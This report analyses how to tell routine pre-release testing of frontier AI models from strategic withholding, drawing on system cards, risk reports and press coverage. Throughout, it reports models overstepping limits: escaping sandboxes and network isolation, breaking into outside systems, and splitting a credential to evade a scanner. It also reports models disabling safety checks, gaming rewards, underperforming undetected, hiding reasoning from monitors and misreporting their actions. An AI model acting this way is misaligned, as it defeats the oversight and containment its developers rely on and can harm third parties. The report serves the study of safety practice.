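# Routine pre-release testing and strategic withholding of AI capabilities: how to tell them apart

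## How an AI model gets from training to the public

AI developers always have models that the public cannot use. Often a model is in routine pre-release testing, which means the developer intends to release it and will use the test results to decide whether and when to do so. In other cases the developer is strategically withholding a model, which means the model works and could be released, but the developer keeps it back for security, for an advantage over rivals, or because a government asked. The two can look the same from outside the company.

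In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its staff heavily used an internal model, Model 2, which appeared stronger than anything it offered customers and had no planned release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Three months later Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen unnamed sources for the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both have models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders cannot try these models, so they must interpret such news using what companies publish, what employees tell reporters and what leaks.

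### Training

This report concerns large language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it, including computer code and commands to other software. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, engineers run a very large body of text through the program and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that most of the other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

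Only the developer's own researchers can use a model at this point, and the public usually learns nothing until much later. Pachocki's essay was an exception, since he published OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its models predict text. He explained that developers usually don't publish such figures because they show competitors where the company stands.

Further training, called post-training, turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that score well. At this stage developers also build in some of their safeguards (measures that limit the harm a model can do), for example by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Other safeguards work outside the model, such as classifiers (separate programs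 that screen conversations and block some of them) and checks on who may have access.

Access is still limited to research staff, and the public hears about this stage mainly when something goes wrong. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation (unwire.hk, *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出*, 2026). The company now requires training environments for its frontier models to be disconnected from the internet, and it assesses safety risks at several stages of development rather than waiting until the end.

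### Checkpoints

Engineers save copies of the weights during training. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports test results for those models. It calls checkpoints "snapshots" and describes tests on several of them. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and so complies with requests that the finished product would refuse.

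Testers need the helpful-only version because a refusal hides whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, the ordinary version refused often enough to lower some scores, so the company took several of its published results from an earlier helpful-only checkpoint.

Inside a company, "a model" can mean an early copy of next month's product, a version stripped of safeguards for testing, or an experiment that nobody planned to sell. Anthropic put Model 2 in the last group and told Axios that its standard research process includes training and evaluating many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. Outsiders seldom learn how many such versions exist.

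### Trials and safety tests inside the company

Once a version works well enough, employees start using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such trial in unusual detail. The company had built a model to work unattended for very long periods, and it gave its own staff limited, monitored access.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which call for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its result publicly. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access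 credential. The model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the complete string never appeared for the scanner to detect.

OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught such failures. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to keep to its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that tracks the whole session and can halt it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity and restored limited access. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because the sample was small and OpenAI graded it itself.

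The public had first heard of this model about two months earlier, when OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. News of a model's achievement quite often comes out before the model is released, or without a release. Acharya and Delaney give an example from 2025 in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August after extensive internal testing, while a second model, with gold-medal-level results at the most prestigious mathematics competition, was to remain internal for months. More recently, Mills reports, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis obtained with an unreleased research version of Claude.

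Employees may also use a model to get their work done. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. This definition covers both an engineer who tests the model for faults and one who uses it to write the company's software. To tell testing apart from withholding, it is more useful to limit the term to using a model for the company's own work, such as coding, research or generating training data, and to exclude testing the model.

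Models in internal deployment may carry fewer safeguards than the versions customers get. A company has a reputation and sales to protect when it releases a model widely, and Stix and colleagues expect those incentives to weaken when only staff will use it. They concede that this is speculative, because companies disclose so little about how they use models internally. One of the few facts they could collect is that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release.

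Alongside all this, testers run formal safety evaluations. They measure what the model can do in dangerous fields, how it responds to harmful requests, and how it behaves when it has tools and little supervision. Anthropic examines several checkpoints during training, then judges the risk from both the version it proposes to release and the trend across the earlier ones.

A worrying test result can change the terms of a release without stopping it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It still released the model, with classifiers running on conversations, controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the weights. The public normally learns of such findings on release day, from the developer's own account.

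### Outside testers and release

Before releasing a model, a developer usually gives some outsiders access to it, including evaluators who look for dangers. Anthropic gives external evaluators a version trained against harmful behaviour, a version without that training, or both, and considers their findings when deciding whether to launch. For Mythos 5.1, the evaluators included METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. Another external partner observed the model exploiting a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and disclosed it.

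Early customers, by contrast, mostly want to know whether the model is any good for their business. Several ran their own tests on Claude Fable 5 before its general release, and Anthropic published their comments in its launch announcement. The public may not know about such a trial until the launch. In March 2026, an accidental data leak revealed the existence of a new Anthropic model. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then confirmed that early-access customers were already testing a model more capable than any it had released.

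In a restricted release, a developer gives a model only to outside users whom the developer or a government has selected. Unlike testers, these users can use the model for their own purposes, although a "research preview" for a few customers can serve for both testing and use. Everyone else knows the model exists and can read what the developer publishes about it, but cannot check whether that information is accurate.

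With general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. People outside the company can then test its claims, which they can't do with a model that stays inside the company. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached this stage in November 2026, for $20 a month. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, collected reactions that were mostly negative. Users found that the model could solve extremely hard problems but was poor at working out what they wanted from it. OpenAI's launch charts, which showed high scores for reasonable prices, gave little indication of that complaint.

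The same model can have both a general and a restricted release. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, including some harmless ones, because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also use it indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and proposes repairs. The public therefore has no direct access to Mythos 5.1 and cannot use the model for some tasks, but can use most of its capabilities through Fable 5.1.

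### Why testing and use overlap

Unlike most products, a language model can be useful to its developer before it is finished. It has most of its abilities well before the developer is satisfied that it is safe to sell, and it can already write software, do research and produce text for training other models. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models as part of the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

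The two activities mixed closely in OpenAI's trial of its long-running model, where the same run exposed a safety failure and produced useful research. The model improperly posted a result to GitHub. That result was a better schedule for adjusting the learning rate during training, and several later record entries in the contest cited it.

Software companies have long used their own unfinished tools, and a new compiler can help build its successor. But a compiler does one job, while a general-purpose model can take on a share of nearly every job in the company, including the work on the next model. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that GPT-6 Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", and that the gain in productivity had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty,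 2026) quotes the post. Sottiaux was writing on social media in launch week and gave no measurements, but he plainly admitted that OpenAI benefited from the wait before release.

Ordinary use inside a company also produces test results. While Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos 5.1, the company's monitoring found that in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or launched helper programs with those checks disabled. Anthropic reported these cases in the system card as safety evidence. Testing, internal deployment and restricted release can also happen at the same time. At one point Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and data generation while certain customers had it in a limited preview and the general public did not have access. Heavy use by employees is therefore by itself poor evidence that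 a company has stopped testing a model and decided to withhold it from the public.

A model can be dangerous even while it is kept inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes growing risks from developing and testing models internally and announces stronger monitoring and containment throughout training.

### The documents that companies publish

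A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will look for, what level of capability counts as a threshold, and which protections must be in place once a model reaches it. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public companion added in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements. Outsiders can read a framework, but it describes what a company intends to do with any model and doesn't show which models exist.

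A system card covers one release. Anthropic publishes one with each model, describing the model's abilities and safeguards and the decision to deploy it. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long.

A risk report is published periodically and covers all of a company's models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic's February 2026 report covers dangers such as novel chemical and biological weapons one at a time. For each, it describes the models concerned, how people use them, the protections in place and the remaining risk. The reports are somewhat out of date when they are published. The August 2026 report, for example, describes the situation on 15 July.

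Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, so a model it never releases will not get one. The risk report is then the only one of these documents where outsiders can expect to read about the model. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a risk report.

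## Routine testing before release: what it consists of and how long it takes

Routine pre-release testing has four features. The developer intends to release the model, and the test results can change whether or when it does. The developer also has a release condition, a stated result or safeguard that, once achieved, would lead it to release the model. Finally, people use the model mainly to learn how it behaves, even if they also get some useful work out of it.

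### The four marks in practice

A developer can run serious safety tests on a model it does not plan to release. In July 2026, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity abilities, OpenAI models escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says the main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

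Outsiders have a harder time seeing whether test results can change a decision. A company that releases every model on schedule may be building good models or ignoring its tests. The best evidence is a developer changing course to its own disadvantage, as OpenAI did when it paused staff access to its long-running model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a smaller example from February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Engineers saw the model gaming its rewards and writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

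Release conditions tend to be loosely worded. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, and senior management can approve or reject the recommendation. An outsider can't tell from the framework when a particular model has qualified for release.

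Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026. According to Xataka (2026), only selected cybersecurity workers could use it at first, and paying customers would get it once it had passed more safety tests. Customers can tell from this condition that they are waiting for safety tests, but not which tests Argon must pass or what score it needs.

The purpose of use is the least clear-cut of the marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that deploying Astra internally helped the company shape its launch safeguards, including a system that monitors customers' sessions for misbehaviour. But staff were using Astra models as coding agents, so OpenAI was also getting software written. It seems fair to call this testing as long as the company monitors the use and uses what it learns to prepare the release. The case is weaker if the use continues for months while nobody is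 preparing a release.

### Comparison with ordinary software

Software companies usually test a new program on progressively larger groups of people. Employees try it first, then invited customers in a closed beta, then anyone who wants to join an open beta. Once the program is finished, engineers often send it to a small share of users and watch for faults before releasing it to the rest. AI developers do much the same with staff trials, early access for some customers, and limited previews.

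The nearest thing to an open beta is a public trial under a code name. On Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, visitors type a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site ranks models by these votes. A developer can enter an unreleased model under an invented name, so that people judge its answers without knowing whose they are. OpenAI tested GPT-4o this way in spring 2024, under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", and released it that May.

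Private trials on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, are a fairly pure form of routine testing. The votes help a developer choose between versions, and strangers' questions do little for the company except test the model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tried on the site before it released Llama 4. A developer that tries 27 versions will leave most of them unreleased, even if it has no wish to hide what they can do. The votes only show which answers people like, so a developer still has to test for dangerous abilities separately.

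Testing a language model differs from testing ordinary software in several ways. Engineers can check a calendar program against a list of what it is supposed to do, but developers have to discover what a language model can do. For example, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

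Testing can also hurt people who never agreed to take part, as it did at Hugging Face. Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a contractor's test environment turned out to have an open internet connection. Anthropic then suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of its pre-release models, whereas software companies rarely have to stop a beta because the testing is too dangerous. It resumed the evaluations after asking testers to seal and check their environments, state the limits of each exercise in the prompt, and watch the model in real time.

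Xataka compares the new way of releasing models with two other industries: medicines, which go through phased trials, and weapons, which only approved buyers can get. The medicine comparison suits routine testing better, because a drug company runs trials so that it can sell the drug, and it can do so once the results are good enough. By contrast, the public can't buy a missile even if it passed every test years ago.

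### How long it takes

Developers announce release dates, but they rarely publish the date when training ended or when employees first used a model. The table lists the few intervals for which a useful starting date is available.

| Model | Earliest dated point | Release status | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended in August 2022 | Released 14 March 2023 | About seven months |
| OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI announced a result from it around May 2026 | Limited to staff on 20 July 2026 | At least two months |
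| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI was discussing its cyber risk by 18 August 2026 | Release began 3 September 2026 | At least 16 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Still in training in February 2026 | No general release by about 1 October 2026 | Still open, and under eight months at that date |

Only GPT-4 has dates for both the end of training and general release. The 16 days for Astra are a minimum, since the model existed before OpenAI discussed its risks in public. Its system card describes an initial period of restricted internal use but gives no dates for it. Mythos Preview went to selected organisations, and Anthropic's reasons for keeping it from everyone else involve more than testing. The public record therefore provides only one figure, about seven months, for a model that is now several years old. This is not enough to establish a typical range for current models.

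Even a complete set of dates would be hard to interpret, because testing now starts before training ends. Anthropic tests several checkpoints during training. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that two of them will examine models during development, with Goodfire analysing them during training runs and METR concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A model released two weeks after training ends may therefore have been tested for months.

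A long gap before release may include considerable time when nobody was testing the model. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks that models practise on) for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. Around the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. After the summer's incidents it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Any of these could delay a launch, and an outsider who saw only the dates could mistake the delay for careful testing or a decision to withhold.

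### Reports of shortened testing

In April 2025, OpenAI faced complaints that it tested too little. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* summarised reports that the company had shortened its safety testing and was relying more on automated evaluations than on human review. Unnamed sources also said it had run some safety checks on earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. Twelve former employees had backed a legal case against OpenAI, warning that its planned restructuring might encourage further shortcuts. OpenAI denied the claims.

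The complaint about time is the hardest to assess. An automated evaluation can run thousands of conversations overnight, so a shorter testing period may include as many tests as a longer one used to. But automation doesn't address the complaint about testing earlier versions. If a developer trains a model further after testing it, the results may no longer apply to the version customers get. Readers of a system card can allow for the difference only if the developer discloses it, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1.

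OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework that same month. According to Digital Watch, the company promised to apply safeguards during development as well as at release. But *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) describes a clause that lets OpenAI change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. If OpenAI then released a model it had been holding for tests, an observer could not be sure whether the model had improved or the requirements had been loosened.

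In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether external safety tests came before or after broad use by their own staff. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said it had completed its external evaluations of cyber-offence, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) before broad internal deployment. Another reported completing its external tests only after its staff were already using its models widely.

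In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. OpenAI was saying at the time that its safety work would slow its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Both have a stake in the lawsuit, so neither is a neutral source on how long the company tests its models.

### OpenAI's requirements of November 2026

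OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think training a model to behave well is enough to prevent harm. It places three barriers around a model: a sandbox with few permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. The company has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would have helped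 on 20 September, when monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached an outside chatbot, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

Next, employees start using the model for real work outside the isolated environment, where it can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and internal messages. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk, so the model has to pass two kinds of behavioural test first. Some tests look for a particular failure, such as getting around a security restriction. In others, testers replay records of earlier work in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, to see how the model tends to act over many ordinary tasks. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 such tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

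Before general release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, attacks the model with automated tools and publishes a system card. For the most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outsiders help the company find its blind spots. Staff also review the alerts from the internal stage for changes in the model's behaviour.

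日本時事新聞 mentions no minimum length for any stage. The requirements could still add time, because OpenAI also wants stronger evidence during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. These documents are modelled on the safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI describes its own version as an aspiration.

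Better paperwork won't help much if the tests miss the problem. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to perform badly on purpose in evaluations, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined than its predecessor to break safety rules. Still, six days after publishing the system card, the company added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

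### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and Codex. On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, it confirmed that it had dropped the plan. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting what it had done.

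Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in some tests the model carried on with a project without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also less truthful than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. But it had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. OpenAI had to choose between a model that persists and one that stops when it should. Training a model to be less lazy may also make it less willing to stop and ask, whereas a programmer can often fix a bug without changing the rest of the program.

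The case has the main features of routine testing. OpenAI had a product, a launch month and a set of tests, and the results changed its decision. It also had a release condition, though Jain described it only as a very high bar for models that go to users. By cancelling just before the conference, OpenAI lost an obvious chance to show off the model. That loss was probably bearable, since GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks earlier and customers already had a strong new model.

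Nearly everything known about the failed tests comes from OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of the company's standards, as did The New York Times, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), but outsiders could not repeat the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has provided some indirect support. Mint reports that the institute found the earlier GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI's own tests had found that GPT-6 Astra kept within its authority better than Sol did, so the two sets of tests evidently measured different things. Still, the institute's result makes it easier to believe that a later Astra model overstepped its instructions.

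A model that fails its tests and stays unreleased has gone through the same process as one that passes. If no result could have stopped the release of GPT-6.1, OpenAI would have been testing it only for show. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* notes that there is no new release date, but this is weak evidence either way, because engineers who don't yet know how to fix a fault can't honestly say how long it will take.

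How OpenAI used the model after the failed tests matters more. Jain was describing the standard for models released to users. OpenAI has a separate set of tests for internal use, so GPT-6.1 could have failed the release tests and passed the internal ones. Staff were still testing the model if they kept it running to reproduce its faults and try out repairs. But if they used it every day for coding and research, and nobody was preparing it for another attempt at release, OpenAI would have been keeping a useful model for itself. The failed tests would then explain why the model wasn't released in October, but not why it stayed inside the company. The case for withholding would be even stronger if a repaired version passed the tests and OpenAI still didn't release it.

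OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If that model was GPT-6.1 with further training, the cancellation amounted to a delay of a few weeks, but if OpenAI built it separately, GPT-6.1 may never reach customers. Xataka reported at the time that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 as a release for now but not as a line of research, which is consistent with both possibilities.

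## Strategic withholding: a definition and the cases that test it

A developer is strategically withholding a capability if four conditions hold together:

1. The capability exists and works.
2. The company could release it at a bearable cost.
3. The company does not release it, or gives it only to selected users.
4. The company's reason for holding back would survive a perfect test result.

The conditions apply to a capability rather than a whole model, because a company can sell a model and still withhold one of its capabilities. "Cost" means the computing power, staff and money needed to serve customers. It excludes the loss of an advantage over rivals, because otherwise a company could always claim that release was too costly, and nothing would count as withholding.

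Anthropic's first Claude model is a useful real case. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained it in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. The model evidently worked. Stix and colleagues cite a press report in which an employee said that Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. It is less certain that Anthropic had the resources for a release, since it was young and a popular chatbot needs a lot of computing power. But the reason it gave for eventually deploying Claude was that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That reason had nothing to do with tests, since only other companies' releases could have narrowed the gap.

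An encyclopedia entry hosted by PrivacyTools gives the need for further internal safety testing as another reason for the delay. Both reasons can be true. Anthropic's own account is better evidence of what the company was thinking, although the company published it afterwards and had an interest in looking restrained.

### The counterfactual question

The definition depends mostly on whether the company would release the model if it passed every test tomorrow. A company that would is testing the model, while one that wouldn't is withholding it, provided the model works and the company could afford to serve it.

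In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was expanding its safety tests of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra but would eventually release it. The release did begin in September.

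In August, however, outsiders had only OpenAI's word for it. Outsiders cannot make a model pass its tests and then see what the company does. A company that meant to keep a model for itself could also say it was only being careful.

The company may not know the answer either. Its managers can put off the decision until the results arrive, and by then a rival may have launched something or a government may have objected. The managers may also disagree. Mills reports a debate within Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and reserve them for internal use. Some insiders think researchers can work out how to control these models, while others say companies should stop training new ones.

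The question also assumes that the company trusts its tests. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the monitors. A company worried about this might refuse to release a model with perfect scores because it put little trust in them. A better test could still change that decision, so it isn't quite withholding. "Every test" therefore has to mean every test the company would believe, including some that nobody has invented yet. If nobody is close to inventing them, though, the public may wait as long as it would for a model the company had decided to keep.

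### Which motives count as strategic

Companies have at least four motives for keeping a model back: protecting a lead over rivals, saving scarce computing power, obeying or pleasing a government, and preventing misuse.

Withholding a model to protect a lead over competitors is the clearest case of strategic withholding. Competitors can use a released model to speed up their own research, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies may therefore become more reluctant to release models that are good at AI research. Competitors can also copy a model by training a cheaper one on its outputs, which is called distillation.

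Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, analyse this second danger mathematically. In their model, a rival buys *n* tokens (small pieces of text) from the market leader and trains a model of quality

*g(n) = q_max − k / n^t*

Here *q_max* is the best quality the rival can reach by copying, which is always below the quality of the leader's model. The number *k* depends on how efficiently the rival trains, and *t*, which is between 0 and 1, depends on how fast it learns. Each extra token helps less than the one before. For example, if *t* is 0.5, the rival needs four times as much text to halve its distance from *q_max*.

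The rival never catches up, but it gets its training data cheaply, so it can undercut the leader's price and win customers who care less about quality. The leader earns something from the text it sells to the rival, though this may not make up for the customers it loses. Sen and colleagues start with the leader's product already on sale, so their results don't show that the leader would do better to withhold it. But the formula doesn't depend on whether the model is safe, so even a perfect safety test wouldn't change the motive to withhold it.

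AI researchers seem to regard this motive as important. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people, mostly researchers, about future models that could automate AI research. Twelve interviewees mentioned competitive advantage as a reason for companies to keep such models internal, 10 mentioned limited computing power, and six mentioned security or the spread of dangerous capabilities. These are predictions, and the counts show only how many people raised each point.

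A shortage of computing power can be either a constraint or a choice. If a company could serve a new model only by cutting off existing customers, it could not release the model at a bearable cost and so is not withholding it. A company that has enough chips but prefers to use them for its own research is withholding the model. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of AI researchers' pay, in which case a company would have good reason to prefer its own research. Outsiders have trouble telling the two situations apart. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in remarks to the Financial Times summarised by AI Directory, said Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand and might not have enough computing power to share its Mythos model more widely, but he could not see Anthropic's records of how it used its chips.

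Withholding a model under government pressure counts as strategic when the company could refuse. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. The article relies on one unnamed source, who said that the administration was still building a framework for testing new models. A company that agrees to such a request may be waiting for the government's tests, or may just want the government's goodwill. If the government issues a binding order instead, the public still goes without the model, but the government, not the company, has decided to withhold it.

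Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a clearer example, because the company had already judged it safe enough for the public. It released the model on 9 June and then, according to the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, withdrew it in response to the government. Better results in Anthropic's own tests would not have helped.

### The disagreement over safety

Preventing misuse is the hardest motive to classify. Suppose a model can break into well-protected computers. If the company is waiting for a classifier that reliably blocks such requests, it is still doing routine testing, because the wait will end once the classifier tests well. If it believes the general public shouldn't have this ability at all, it is withholding strategically, because no test result will change its mind and a higher score on a hacking test would make it more certain.

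Writers disagree partly because they use "strategic" in different ways. Some take it to mean "for the company's own gain", so they think it insults a company that responsibly forgoes sales to protect the public. Stix and colleagues are careful about this when they discuss Voice Engine, an OpenAI speech system. They report that OpenAI finished it in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024, using the early version for safety research in between. They praise OpenAI's caution and say they mention the case only to show that a system can stay internal for more than a year.

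Others doubt that companies can separate caution from self-interest. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing. It points out that Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public and two months later released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* similarly says that government limits advertise a product as too powerful for ordinary people before they can buy it.

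The quick release of Fable is weak evidence for the cynics' view. A company that was really waiting for safeguards would also release the model once it had them, and it could plausibly build them in two months. Anthropic could also have been sincere about the danger and still welcomed the publicity.

There is a good argument for putting models withheld for safety reasons in a separate category, because better safeguards may eventually end a hold meant to prevent misuse but won't end one meant to protect a lead. But a company that withholds a powerful model for safety reasons can use it just as freely as one that does so out of greed, and outsiders can observe a company's access to the model more easily than its motives. It makes sense to count withholding to prevent misuse as strategic whenever no believable test would end it, and to judge separately whether it is wise.

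### Cases that resemble withholding

An unfinished research model may excel at mathematics and still be useless as a product. Acharya and Delaney place OpenAI's 2025 mathematics olympiad model in a "hidden frontier" of internal systems, but a model can belong there without being ready to sell. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal deployment from development, the stage when a company has built a tool but not yet put it to work. Once employees rely on a model for a particular job, the company can no longer say the model isn't ready for that job.

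Some models cost too much to serve. The mid-2026 forum essay *Model access for third-parties* distinguishes non-release from high prices and usage limits, which leave a model available in principle but prevent outsiders from using it as heavily as the company's own staff. A high price that covers the cost of serving the model isn't withholding. A price set far above that cost to stop nearly everyone from using the model would have much the same effect as withholding it.

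OpenAI was not withholding GPT-6.1 Astra when it cancelled the failed model's October launch, provided it would have released a repaired version.

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step. If the developer uses early users' experience to decide when the next group gets the model, the stages are part of testing. But a developer may also delay wider access for a few months so that defenders can repair their software before attackers can use the model. No test result would shorten that delay, so the developer is withholding the model for a limited time, even if it has announced the end date.

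Companies can also release a model but withhold some of its abilities from the public. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, which passed some conversations to an Opus model instead of answering them itself. Anthropic told Fortune that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). By that measure, most customers got nearly the whole model, but someone who wanted it for security research might have lost the part they needed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company had no clear timeline for offering the less restricted Mythos 5 to more vetted users.

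In comments on *Model access for third-parties*, outside safety researchers complained that Fable refused some work related to AI research. One commenter wrote that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had no access to a version without that restriction. Worries about misuse could explain the restriction, but the restriction would also deny competitors a tool that Anthropic's own researchers might be using.

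### Secrecy

Secrecy is a separate matter. A company can announce a model that it is withholding, or test one without telling anyone.

| | Disclosed | Secret |
|---|---|---|
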